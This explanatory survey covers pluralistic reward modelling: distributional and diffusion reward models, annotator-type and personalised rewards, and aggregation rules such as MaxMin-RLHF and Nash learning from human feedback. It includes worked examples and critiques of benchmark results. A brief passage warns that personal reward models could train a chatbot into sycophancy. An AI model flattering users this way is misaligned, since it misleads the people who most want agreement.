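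A normal distribution fitted to polarised ratings can make the lowest ratings look either worse or better than they are. If half of people rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with these values puts about 20% of people between 2.5 and 3.5, although nobody gave a rating in that range, and its 0.01 quantile is −1.65, far below the lowest rating anyone gave. If 5% rate the response 1 and 95% rate it 5, the mean is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The 0.01 quantile of the normal distribution is then 2.77, although 5% of people gave a rating of 1. Risk-averse scoring based on this quantile would therefore be too harsh on the evenly divided response and would understate the harm to the minority in the second case.

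DPL's categorical version can represent a distribution with two separate peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar method. A language model takes a prompt and a response, and the probabilities it assigns to a range of whole-number ratings form the predicted distribution. The loss for a comparison uses DPL's categorical formula, except that equal ratings count as no win for either response instead of half a win for each.

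This small change can create peaks unrelated to disagreement. Suppose there are ten ratings, and the labels on a pair split evenly because annotators have no preference. If the model predicts the same uniform distribution over the ratings for both responses, they tie 10% of the time, so each wins only 45% of the time and the average loss is 0.80. If it predicts that one response always gets a 5 and the other gets a 1 half the time and a 10 half the time, each wins 50% of the time and the loss falls to 0.69. Under DPL's formula, both predictions have a loss of 0.69. The loss on this pair therefore favours false peaks without DPL's formula, though comparisons with other responses may correct them.

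Each preference label also pushes the preferred response towards the highest rating and the other towards the lowest, so the ratings have no fixed meaning. To fix their meaning, the paper adds labels that mark a response as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to keep its probability in the matching part of the scale. The three quality classes are equivalent to two thresholds, as in the method of Fang and colleagues.

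The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Adding the quality labels changed the averages by less than one percentage point. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and several peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. Benchmark accuracy doesn't support either interpretation, because it depends only on which response gets the higher score.

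### Diffusion reward models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid choosing a shape in advance. They borrow a method from image generation, in which a network learns to remove random noise step by step. During training they take a known reward r₀, mix it with normal noise ε, and have the network predict the noise from

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

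where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network also receives a summary of the prompt and response from a language model whose weights stay fixed. To score a response, the developer starts from pure noise and lets the network remove it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sampled rewards, and their histogram can have any number of peaks.

One version was trained on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. A second version uses pairwise labels, which don't provide a known reward to add noise to. It therefore uses invented rewards of 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the other, and combines this with a Bradley–Terry loss.

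The invented rewards change what the distribution means. With the noise-removal loss alone, the network would learn to return 0.5 as often as the response wins its comparisons and −0.5 otherwise. The average would be the response's win rate minus one half, which gives the same order as Borda count. If everyone ranked a response above the same half of its rivals, its distribution would have two equal peaks even though nobody disagreed about it. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss changes this result but provides no information about disagreement.

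The version trained on ratings averaged 66.2% accuracy across several benchmarks, and the version trained on pairwise comparisons averaged 65.8%. URM, an existing model that predicts only a mean and variance, scored 66.1%, so predicting a more flexible distribution brought no clear gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ratings-trained version on HelpSteer2 by measuring how far its predicted distribution for each response was from the distribution of repeated human ratings, which they number from 0 to 4. The Wasserstein distance in the table is the average number of rating points that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and L₁ distance compare the probabilities of each rating, regardless of how far apart the ratings are. Lower values are better for all three.

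| Quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall rating distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | One normal distribution for all | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Helpfulness | Single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall rating distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
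| Correctness | One normal distribution for all | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Correctness | Single score | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model was closest on every measure for helpfulness. For correctness, it did worse on two of the three measures than predicting the overall rating distribution for every response.

Much of the distance of 0.8 rating points may come from the small number of ratings, since each response has only three to five. Suppose the true shares of the five possible ratings are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that predicted these shares exactly would still have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.7 from a sample of three ratings and 0.6 from a sample of five.

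Wang and colleagues' comparison did not include DPL or a classifier like that of Zhang and colleagues, which also predicts a different distribution for each response. It therefore does not show that diffusion works better than simpler distributional models.

They also checked whether the model predicts several peaks for responses that divide people. For helpfulness, it did so for 63.2% of responses that had both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several predicted peaks are therefore limited evidence of disagreement. As a yes-or-no test for telling the two groups apart, their presence would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.63, similar to the rating classifier's 0.648, although the tasks differ.

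The human ratings themselves may not have two real peaks. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28.2% of the sets of helpfulness ratings and treat this as evidence of structured disagreement. But three ratings drawn from the single-peaked distribution above would leave a gap between them about 40% of the time. To tell a response that polarises raters from one that merely gets a wide range of ratings, researchers would need many more ratings per response than these datasets provide.

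## Modelling types of annotators and individual annotators

DPL estimates a separate distribution of utilities for each response, but it does not model how each person's tastes correlate the utilities of different responses. A developer can instead try to infer the hidden variable, either as the type of annotator who gave a label or as that individual annotator's preferences. The model then has a complete reward function for each type or person, which preserves these correlations.

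In the earlier example of two long answers and a short one, a person whose taste for length is t has utilities 0.6 + t, 0.5 + t and 0.4. This one number per person explains both why everyone prefers the first long answer to the second and why people disagree about whether a long answer is better than the short one.

Personal reward functions also avoid some comparisons between people. In Populations 1 and 2, half the people prefer b to a, and the labels don't show which half has more at stake. A developer who serves each person separately only needs to know which half that person is in.

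Modelling types of annotators or individual annotators usually requires the developer to link labels to annotators, which creates a privacy risk. In the Pell Grant example, a model that infers which students want to hear about the grant has in effect inferred their family income. Replacing names with random codes does not remove this risk, because the pattern of choices still reveals the information.

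### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the population consists of K types and train a separate DPO model for each. Since they do not know anyone's type, they use expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating people's types and refitting the models:

1. Start with one model per type and an estimate η_k of each type's share of the population.
2. For each annotator i, calculate the probability γ_ik that the annotator belongs to type k, given all of that person's labels.
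3. Set each type's share to the average of γ_ik over annotators. Retrain each type's model on everyone's labels, giving annotator i's labels the weight γ_ik.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If P_k(ℓ_ij) is the probability that type k's model assigns to annotator i's j-th label, step 2 uses

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_m \eta_m \prod_j P_m(\ell_{ij})}.$$

Suppose there are two equally common types and an annotator has given three labels. The model for type 1 assigns these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the model for type 2 assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.224 and 0.072, so the annotator belongs to type 1 with probability 0.224/0.296, or about 0.76. Step 3 then gives these labels a weight of 0.76 when training type 1's model and 0.24 when training type 2's. If type 1 made up only 20% of the population, the probability would be 0.44.

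When types differ only moderately, it takes many labels to assign an annotator to a type with confidence. Suppose two equally common types prefer opposite responses in every pair, and annotators pick the response their type prefers 60% of the time. An annotator who gives 32 labels will pick her type's preferred response about 19 times, which gives a probability of 0.92 that she belongs to that type.

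The K models also need to start out different. If they begin as identical copies, step 2 sets every annotator's probability of belonging to each type equal to that type's share, so all the models train on the same mix of labels and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from groups found by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, but they warn that EM remains sensitive to its starting point.

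One experiment tested the method on simulated annotators based on opinion polls from four countries. Each of 1,500 training annotators answered 32 questions, with each answer drawn from the poll results for that annotator's country. The simulation then picked another answer at random as the rejected one. The table shows how often the trained models ranked the two answers correctly.

| Training method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
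|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Groups found by k-means | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Types found by EM | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, by about three points, but lowered it for Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by group size, its gain over a single model was 0.3 points. The evaluation also favoured the methods with several models, because it scored each country with whichever model suited that country best.

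Even knowing the countries raised the weighted average by only 0.9 points. One likely reason is that the simulation drew each answer separately, so annotators from the same country could easily disagree. EM did widen the average DPO reward gap between chosen and rejected answers (from 1.19 to 1.56 for Mexico). But accuracy for Mexico fell slightly, so the wider gap shows only that the models became more confident.

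### Types among real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha tried a similar approach on human labels in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026). They used a dataset that contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and records who gave each label. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that learned a vector for each of 21 annotators, used these vectors to split the annotators into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

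All three figures are close to what guessing would give, so we can learn little from them about whether two real groups existed. The vectors are not convincing evidence either. With vectors of length 8, Shashidhar and colleagues list seven pairs of annotators whose cosine similarity was above 0.7 or below −0.7, and they take such values as a sign of related or opposed tastes. But among the 210 pairs formed by 21 random vectors of that length, we would expect about seven to be that similar or opposed. When the researchers doubled the length of the vectors, they listed different pairs, with similarities no larger than 0.45.

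Types found this way can therefore be unstable, and a developer should check whether the same people are grouped together when training starts from a different point or uses a different subset of their labels. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that tastes may also vary continuously, but they defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data.

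### Variational preference learning

Another approach replaces the list of types with a vector z that can take any value, so people can fall between types. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together. An encoder takes several labelled pairs from one person and outputs a normal distribution over z. A reward model takes a response and a z drawn from this distribution, and outputs a reward for that person.

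In the version for language models, a pretrained model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder processes each labelled pair separately and combines the results with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{label} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{the person's other labels}) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

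where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed prior distribution. The first term is higher when z helps predict another label from the same person. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, so it pays to move only as far as the person's labels justify. A new user labels a few pairs, the encoder produces a distribution over z, and neither network needs retraining.

The researchers simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. In one version, one user chose the more helpful response and the other chose the more honest one. A harder version had four users, each judging by a different quality. In a separate test about pets, two users agreed on the best and worst animals but disagreed about the order of the other two. The table shows accuracy for models based on GPT-2.

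| Reward model | Two users | Four users | Pets, disputed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| Mean-and-variance or categorical DPL | 49.6% | 52.9% | 70.6% |
| Variational preference learning | 74.8% | 61.5% | 100% |

The result of the comparison with two users was almost inevitable, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed. Any single ranking that was right for one user was therefore wrong for the other. DPL has the same limit when it is tested on predicting an individual's choice, which it was not designed to do. The 74.8% is more informative because it shows that the encoder could extract the user's criterion from a few labels. The drop to 61.5% with four users shows that this became much harder when users' preferences partly overlapped.

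Each simulated user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed set. Real people would probably have to answer more. If two users disagree on every question and never make mistakes, one answer is enough to tell them apart. If they give the wrong answer 25% of the time, the majority of three answers identifies the right user 84% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 93% of the time. When Poddar and colleagues flipped 25% of the answers at test time, their method still beat the others, especially with more answers per user. When they flipped 50%, the answers contained no information, and the method did no better than Bradley–Terry.

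An error rate of that size is realistic, judging by how often the ten people described earlier changed their answers after three days.

### Why reward scale causes trouble

The rewards for different values of z can have very different scales. If one user's labels are perfectly consistent, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as that user's reward gaps grow, while another user's mistakes keep their own gaps small. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on how consistent each user's labels are and how long training lasted, not only on how much each user cares.

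The scale of each user's rewards matters when a developer trains one system for all values of z. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another, the second user's rewards will dominate training. The same Kullback–Leibler penalty will also restrain the system much less for that user.

Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data:

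$$r'(a, z) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[P(a \succ b \mid z)\big].$$

If we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, the new rewards run from 0.30 to 0.70 for the first user and from 0.17 to 0.83 for the second. The second user's gap between the best and worst responses is now less than twice the first user's, instead of ten times.

This new reward is a Borda count for one person, so it too hides how strongly that person prefers one response to another. That does less harm here, because the developer does not add up different people's rewards to choose a single response. In simulated navigation and object-moving tasks, the rescaled rewards led to better performance than the original ones.

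### Personal weights on shared rewards

A person's reward function can also be a weighted combination of a few reward functions that everyone shares. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person i's reward for a response as

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x, y),$$

where the R_b are the shared rewards and the weights w_ib are non-negative and sum to one. Such a model is low-rank, because a table of every person's rewards for every response could be rebuilt from B numbers per person and B numbers per response. The same idea underlies many systems that recommend products from the ratings of other customers.

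Training fits the shared rewards and everyone's weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. Each person's loss is averaged over their labels, so annotators who label more do not count for more. For a new user, the developer keeps the shared rewards fixed and fits only that user's weights. Bose and colleagues do not specify in advance what each shared reward represents. One might come to represent detail and another brevity, but they could also be hard to interpret.

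Suppose the detailed answer in a pair scores 2 points higher than the brief one under one shared reward and 2 points lower under the other. For a person who puts a weight of 0.7 on the first reward, the detailed answer scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 higher overall, so they choose it 69% of the time. The estimated weight would have a standard error of about 0.17 after ten labels on such pairs, and about 0.09 after 40. Ten labels can therefore suggest which reward a person weights more, but they are too few to estimate the weight precisely.

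*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports a similar number of labels for a related method, which adapts to an unknown user with a few dozen pairs. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns.

Choosing questions well can reduce how many are needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) picks each new pair according to how uncertain the current estimate is, and penalises large weights so that a few answers cannot produce an extreme fit. Poddar and colleagues also chose questions by how much they would reveal about z, and in a simulated control task this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

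In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) address sparse data by learning a good starting point for the weights. During training, they split each person's labels into two parts, move the weights a few steps from the shared starting point to fit one part, and test the result on the other. They use the errors to improve the starting point and the shared rewards, so that a few steps will work better for the next person. They report that this consistently beat other personal reward models on personalised preference datasets.

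With a shared starting point, people with unusual tastes begin with weights suited to others and may need more labels to move away from them. Cai and colleagues therefore give extra weight to people whose labels the model predicts badly. This could help minorities, but people who answer carelessly are also hard to predict, so the method may give them extra weight too.

### Testing personal rewards

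None of these methods is clearly the best. Bose and colleagues argue that variational preference learning needs a lot of data from each user and generalises poorly to new users with few labels, and they report better results for LoRe. But *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that variational preference learning was the strongest reward-factorization baseline on three datasets of recommendation explanations, in a comparison that included LoRe. The paper's own method matched it without any labelled pairs from the user.

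That comparison measured how much the text chosen from 64 candidates overlapped with a reference text, which is only a rough guide to whether someone would have liked it. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers can hold back some of a person's labels and try to predict them, but they can't ask the people in an old dataset to judge a chatbot's new responses. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, and such judges tend to favour majority tastes.

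Accurate predictions of what people like also create a problem, because people may like responses that are bad for them, such as sycophantic ones. In a shared reward model, labels from people who prefer to be corrected partly offset labels from people who want the chatbot to agree with them. A personal reward model lacks this offset, so it would teach the chatbot to agree most with the people who most want agreement.

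A developer could limit this by using one common reward for accuracy and safety and letting personal weights affect only qualities such as length and tone. This separation is difficult when the shared rewards are learned, because one learned reward may combine a preference for a friendly tone with a preference for being agreed with.

### Adapting from examples in the input

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to predict a person's choice on a new pair from a list of that person's comparisons. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new person only through this input.

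They analyse a simplified network with one layer. Let φ be the difference between the features of two responses, and let z be 1 if the person prefers the first response and −1 otherwise. The network summarises N comparisons by their average,

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\, \phi_l,$$

and predicts that the person will prefer the first response of a new pair with probability σ(μ̂ᵀUφ_q), where φ_q is the feature difference for the new pair and U is a matrix learned in training. To be right for everyone, U would have to turn each person's summary into that person's true weights θ.

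No single matrix U can generally turn the summary into the right weights for everyone, because the summary doesn't grow in proportion to the weights. Suppose there is only one feature and φ is always 1 or −1. With unlimited comparisons, the summary is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a person with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a person with θ = 4. A U of 2.16 is right for the first person but gives the second a weight of 2.09 instead of 4, so the network predicts that the second person chooses the option they prefer 89% of the time instead of 98%.

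When there are several features, the flattening can also distort their relative importance. If two independent features each take the values 1 and −1, a person with weights of 4 and 1 has a summary of 0.95 and 0.04. The second feature appears to matter about a twentieth as much as the first, instead of a quarter as much.

Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only the one-layer network, so it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that pairwise labels are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unseen people. As explained earlier, unlimited labels on varied pairs do determine a person's weights under the Bradley–Terry model. The obstacle is the one-layer network's fixed linear step, which a deeper network might not have.

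They propose adding response times, based on the same drift-diffusion model that Echenique and colleagues use. In that model, a person's utility difference equals half the average label divided by the average response time:

$$\phi^\top \theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid \phi]}{\mathbb{E}[t \mid \phi]}.$$

For the person with θ = 4, the average label on a pair with φ = 1 is 0.96 and the average time is 0.12, and these averages correctly recover θ = 4. The right-hand side is now linear in θ, so one matrix works for everyone. But the averages require several answers to the same question. In the theory, these answers come from several annotators who share the same weights, so the method again requires knowing which annotators belong to the same type.

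In a simulation, the researchers trained GPT-2 on two clusters of people and tested it on a third. Accuracy fell from 92.5% on people like those in training to 69.4% on the new cluster. Adding response times lowered accuracy slightly on familiar people, to 90.5%, but raised it to 87.5% on the new cluster.

They also used real choices by 42 people who each answered between 60 and 200 questions. Each question offered two options, and each option gave a 50% chance of one food and a 50% chance of another. The table shows how accurately GPT-2 predicted choices after reading 4, 8 or 16 examples.

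| People tested | Input | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Labels only | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Similar to training | Labels and times | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| New type | Labels only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| New type | Labels and times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

With 16 examples, using response times raised accuracy on the new type by about seven points. This is some of the more direct evidence on real people, though choosing between snacks is much simpler than choosing between chatbot responses. The features also came from each person's own ratings of the foods, so the network already had detailed information about individual tastes. The published comparison omits a useful baseline, which is to predict that people choose the option whose foods they rated higher in total.

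### Sets of reward functions from anonymous labels

Training with Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, does not require knowing who gave each label. A reward function is Pareto-optimal here if no other function agrees with all the labels it agrees with and at least one more. The researchers prove that, if labels contain no mistakes, each group's own reward function is Pareto-optimal. A developer who finds enough Pareto-optimal functions can therefore hope to have one for each group.

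The search starts from random candidate functions. It repeatedly selects candidates with the random-order procedure described earlier and then adds small random changes to them.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on the coin-toss simulation that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used for DPL. For each outcome of the toss, they used a small set of labels, equal to 2% of the training data, to pick the best-fitting function from the final set. POPL found a suitable function for each outcome, while an older method based on the Bradley–Terry model did so for only one. In a grid world where two simulated groups preferred different doors, POPL produced a route through each door.

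The theorem's converse is false, because a Pareto-optimal function need not belong to anyone. The earlier Populations 3 and 4 have identical anonymous labels but contain different rankings of three responses. Each of the six possible rankings matches a set of labels that no other ranking matches. POPL would therefore return all six for both populations, although each contains only two.

Mistakes cause a similar problem. In population A, where everyone wavers between a and b, the labels contradict one another as they do in a divided population. POPL would keep one function that favours a and another that favours b, as if there were two groups. A developer still needs several labels from the same person to learn whether a particular function describes anyone's preferences, or which function to use for a new user.

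## Choosing one response for people who disagree

A chatbot that cannot tell its users apart has to treat them all alike, and knowing how their utilities are distributed does not settle what it should do. In the Pell Grant example, suppose again that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the well-off 80% of users and 10 to the poorer 20%, and that omitting it is worth 0 to everyone. Even if the developer knows these numbers exactly, common rules disagree:

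| Rule | Score for mentioning | Score for omitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.2 | 0 | Mention |
| Majority vote | 20% | 80% | Omit |
| True 0.01 quantile | −1 | 0 | Omit |
| 0.01 quantile of a normal fit | −9.03 | 0 | Omit |

### When a low quantile protects people

The last row uses a normal distribution with the correct mean, 1.2, and the correct standard deviation, 4.4. Its 0.01 quantile is about −9, although no user's utility is below −1. The score is so low because the poorer students benefit so much. If mentioning the grant is worth g to them, the mean is 0.2g − 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4(g + 1), so the quantile is

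$$0.2g - 0.8 - 2.326 \times 0.4\,(g + 1) \approx -0.73g - 1.73.$$

Each extra unit of benefit to the poorer students lowers the score by 0.73. If the information were worth 100 to them instead of 10, the score would fall to about −75.

The true quantile stays at −1 whatever g is, so the benefit neither raises nor lowers it. Risk-averse scoring in effect compares how satisfied the least satisfied users are under each response, provided they make up more than 1% of the population. Here the least satisfied users are the well-off students, who are mildly bored.

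The same rule works well when the lowest rewards reflect real harm. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one response to another, giving it a reward of 1 rather than 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and give it −10, but also give the alternative 0.5. The offensive response has the higher Borda count, 0.53 to 0.47. However, its average reward is −0.1 and its 0.01 quantile is −10, while both are 0.5 for the alternative, so choosing by either measure would select the alternative.

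In this example a response hurts the minority, whereas in the Pell Grant example leaving out the information hurts them. A low quantile does not reflect the harm of omission if the developer scores omission as 0 for everyone. Using mention as the baseline instead would reverse the choice, so a developer who uses risk-averse scoring has to decide which response is the harmless default. This is fairly easy for a request to help with vandalism, where a refusal does most people little harm, and much harder for advice that some people need.

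### Averaging rewards

Average utility favours mentioning the grant if the poorer students make up more than one eleventh (about 9%) of the users. Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that choices determine only the differences between a type's rewards, so a developer cannot learn where each type's zero lies. They argue that a sound rule should therefore rank the responses in the same order whatever constant is added to each type's rewards.

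Let r_u(y) be the reward of response y for type u, and let f combine the rewards of all the types into one score. Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule with this property must be affine:

$$f(y) = w_0 + \sum_u w_u\, r_u(y).$$

With such a rule, the unknown constants shift every response's score by the same amount. The proof assumes that f is monotone or continuous, and that there are enough possible responses for rewards to take any value in an interval. The cube of an average also meets the condition, which concerns only the order of responses, but it gives the same ranking as the average.

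The result does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues think that weighting everyone equally is the natural choice and that any other weighting needs a strong justification.

The theorem also covers only rules that score each response from that response's rewards alone. Shirali and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to Borda count, which also uses the rewards of other responses and keeps the same order whatever the constants are. It doesn't apply to worst-case regret either, for the same reason. A group's regret is its reward for its favourite response minus its reward for the chosen one, so the constants cancel. Mentioning the grant gives the well-off students a regret of 1, and omitting it gives the poorer students a regret of 10, so a developer who minimises the largest regret mentions the grant.

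The scale of the fitted rewards is a further difficulty, because the gaps between them also depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose the well-off students were simply more careful annotators, and their fitted gap was −3 instead of −1. The average would then fall to −0.4, and the chatbot would omit the grant.

Echenique and colleagues see response times as a way to put people's utilities on a common scale. They relate this to Arrow's theorem that no voting procedure can satisfy a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness at once. They credit d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) with showing that the theorem depends on treating utilities as purely ordinal and incomparable between people. But the common scale is partly an assumption, because their method assumes that everyone has the same decision boundary.

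### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take their goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which seeks to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. They train one chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r_u(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

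The developer first finds the groups by expectation-maximization, as described earlier, but assigns each annotator to exactly one group and trains a reward model for each group. Then, at every training step, the developer finds the group with the lowest reward under the current chatbot and makes a PPO update for that group.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They also trained chatbots on a single reward model with different ratios of group A to group B. In one dataset, the reward model correctly predicted 42% of group B's preferences at a ratio of 10 to 1, compared with 70% at an even ratio. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answer over the original model's (Tulu2-7B).

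| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group first | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The new method had the highest win rate for group B in all three pairs. But it appears to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of both groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the gains for B are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

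The theorem of Shirali and colleagues rules this method out as a general rule, because the minimum depends on each group's zero. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot can mention the grant to a randomly chosen share of users. If we ignore the penalty term, the share that is best for the worst-off group depends entirely on a convention:

| Convention | Share of users who see the grant |
|---|---|
| Omitting it is worth 0 to both groups | 0% |
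| Mentioning it is worth 0 to both groups | 100% |
| Each group's worse option is worth 0 | 9% |
| Each group's worse option is worth 0 and its better one 1 | 50% |
| The starting chatbot is worth 0 to both groups | Same as before training |

In the third row, for example, a share p gives well-off students 1 − p and poorer students 10p, which are equal when p is 1/11. In the last row, any change from the starting chatbot makes one group worse off, so training changes nothing. None of these conventions affects anyone's choices, so the developer cannot use any amount of preference data to determine which one is right.

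The rule also ignores the size of each group, so a group with 1% of the people can determine the outcome for everyone else. *MPO* (2025) raises two practical objections as well: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Rules that need only pairwise shares

Average utility, low quantiles and the position of the worst-off group all require more information than anonymous pairwise labels provide. Some voting rules need only the share of people who prefer each response to each alternative. In an appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these are exactly the rules whose result never changes when two people swap some of their pairwise preferences, as long as both still have consistent rankings afterwards.

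Borda count, Copeland's rule and the maximin rule all pass this test. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals a response beats by majority and subtracts the number it loses to. The maximin rule judges a response by its worst result against any rival, not by how it serves the least satisfied people, as the name might suggest. A developer could therefore learn the shares once and choose among these rules later without collecting new labels.

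Majority comparisons do not always produce a winner. Suppose students disagree about which kind of funding a chatbot should discuss first:

| Share of students | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Grants, loans, scholarships |
| 35% | Loans, scholarships, grants |
| 25% | Scholarships, grants, loans |

Suppose 65% of people prefer grants to loans, 75% prefer loans to scholarships, and 60% prefer scholarships to grants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that preferences can contain such cycles, which a model that gives each response a single score cannot represent.

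Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, handle cycles by letting the chatbot mix its responses. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the chatbot that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

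This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two chatbots, so no opponent can win more than half of its comparisons against π*. In the funding example, the solution discusses grants first 50% of the time, loans 20% and scholarships 30%. Against an opponent that always starts with grants, it loses 0.2 × 0.30 on average from the times it starts with loans and gains 0.3 × 0.20 from the times it starts with scholarships, which cancel out. These probabilities do not match the groups' sizes, since loans have more supporters than scholarships but come first less often.

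Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, a result that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Munos and colleagues.

If one response beats every other by majority, Nash learning without a penalty always selects it. In the earlier three-response example, where a beats each of the others by a 60% majority but Borda count puts b first, Nash learning selects a whether or not c is in the set. But with only two responses it reduces to a majority vote, so in the Pell Grant example it always selects the response that omits the grant.

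### How much average utility can a rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a factor s multiplies the utility gaps. Their lower bound on distortion, D(s), is about 5 when s is 10 and close to s/2 when s is large. The bound applies to every method when each person gives a single label. With more labels per person, it still applies to every method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others.

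Nash learning matches this bound exactly, so no method that uses one label per person has a better guarantee. The proof is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. Because the logistic function is steepest at zero, the share of people who prefer x to y satisfies

$$p(x, y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\leq\; s\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\, U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(s) - 1/2}{s}.$$

Let x be the Nash solution and y the chatbot with the highest average utility. The Nash solution wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore, U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(s).

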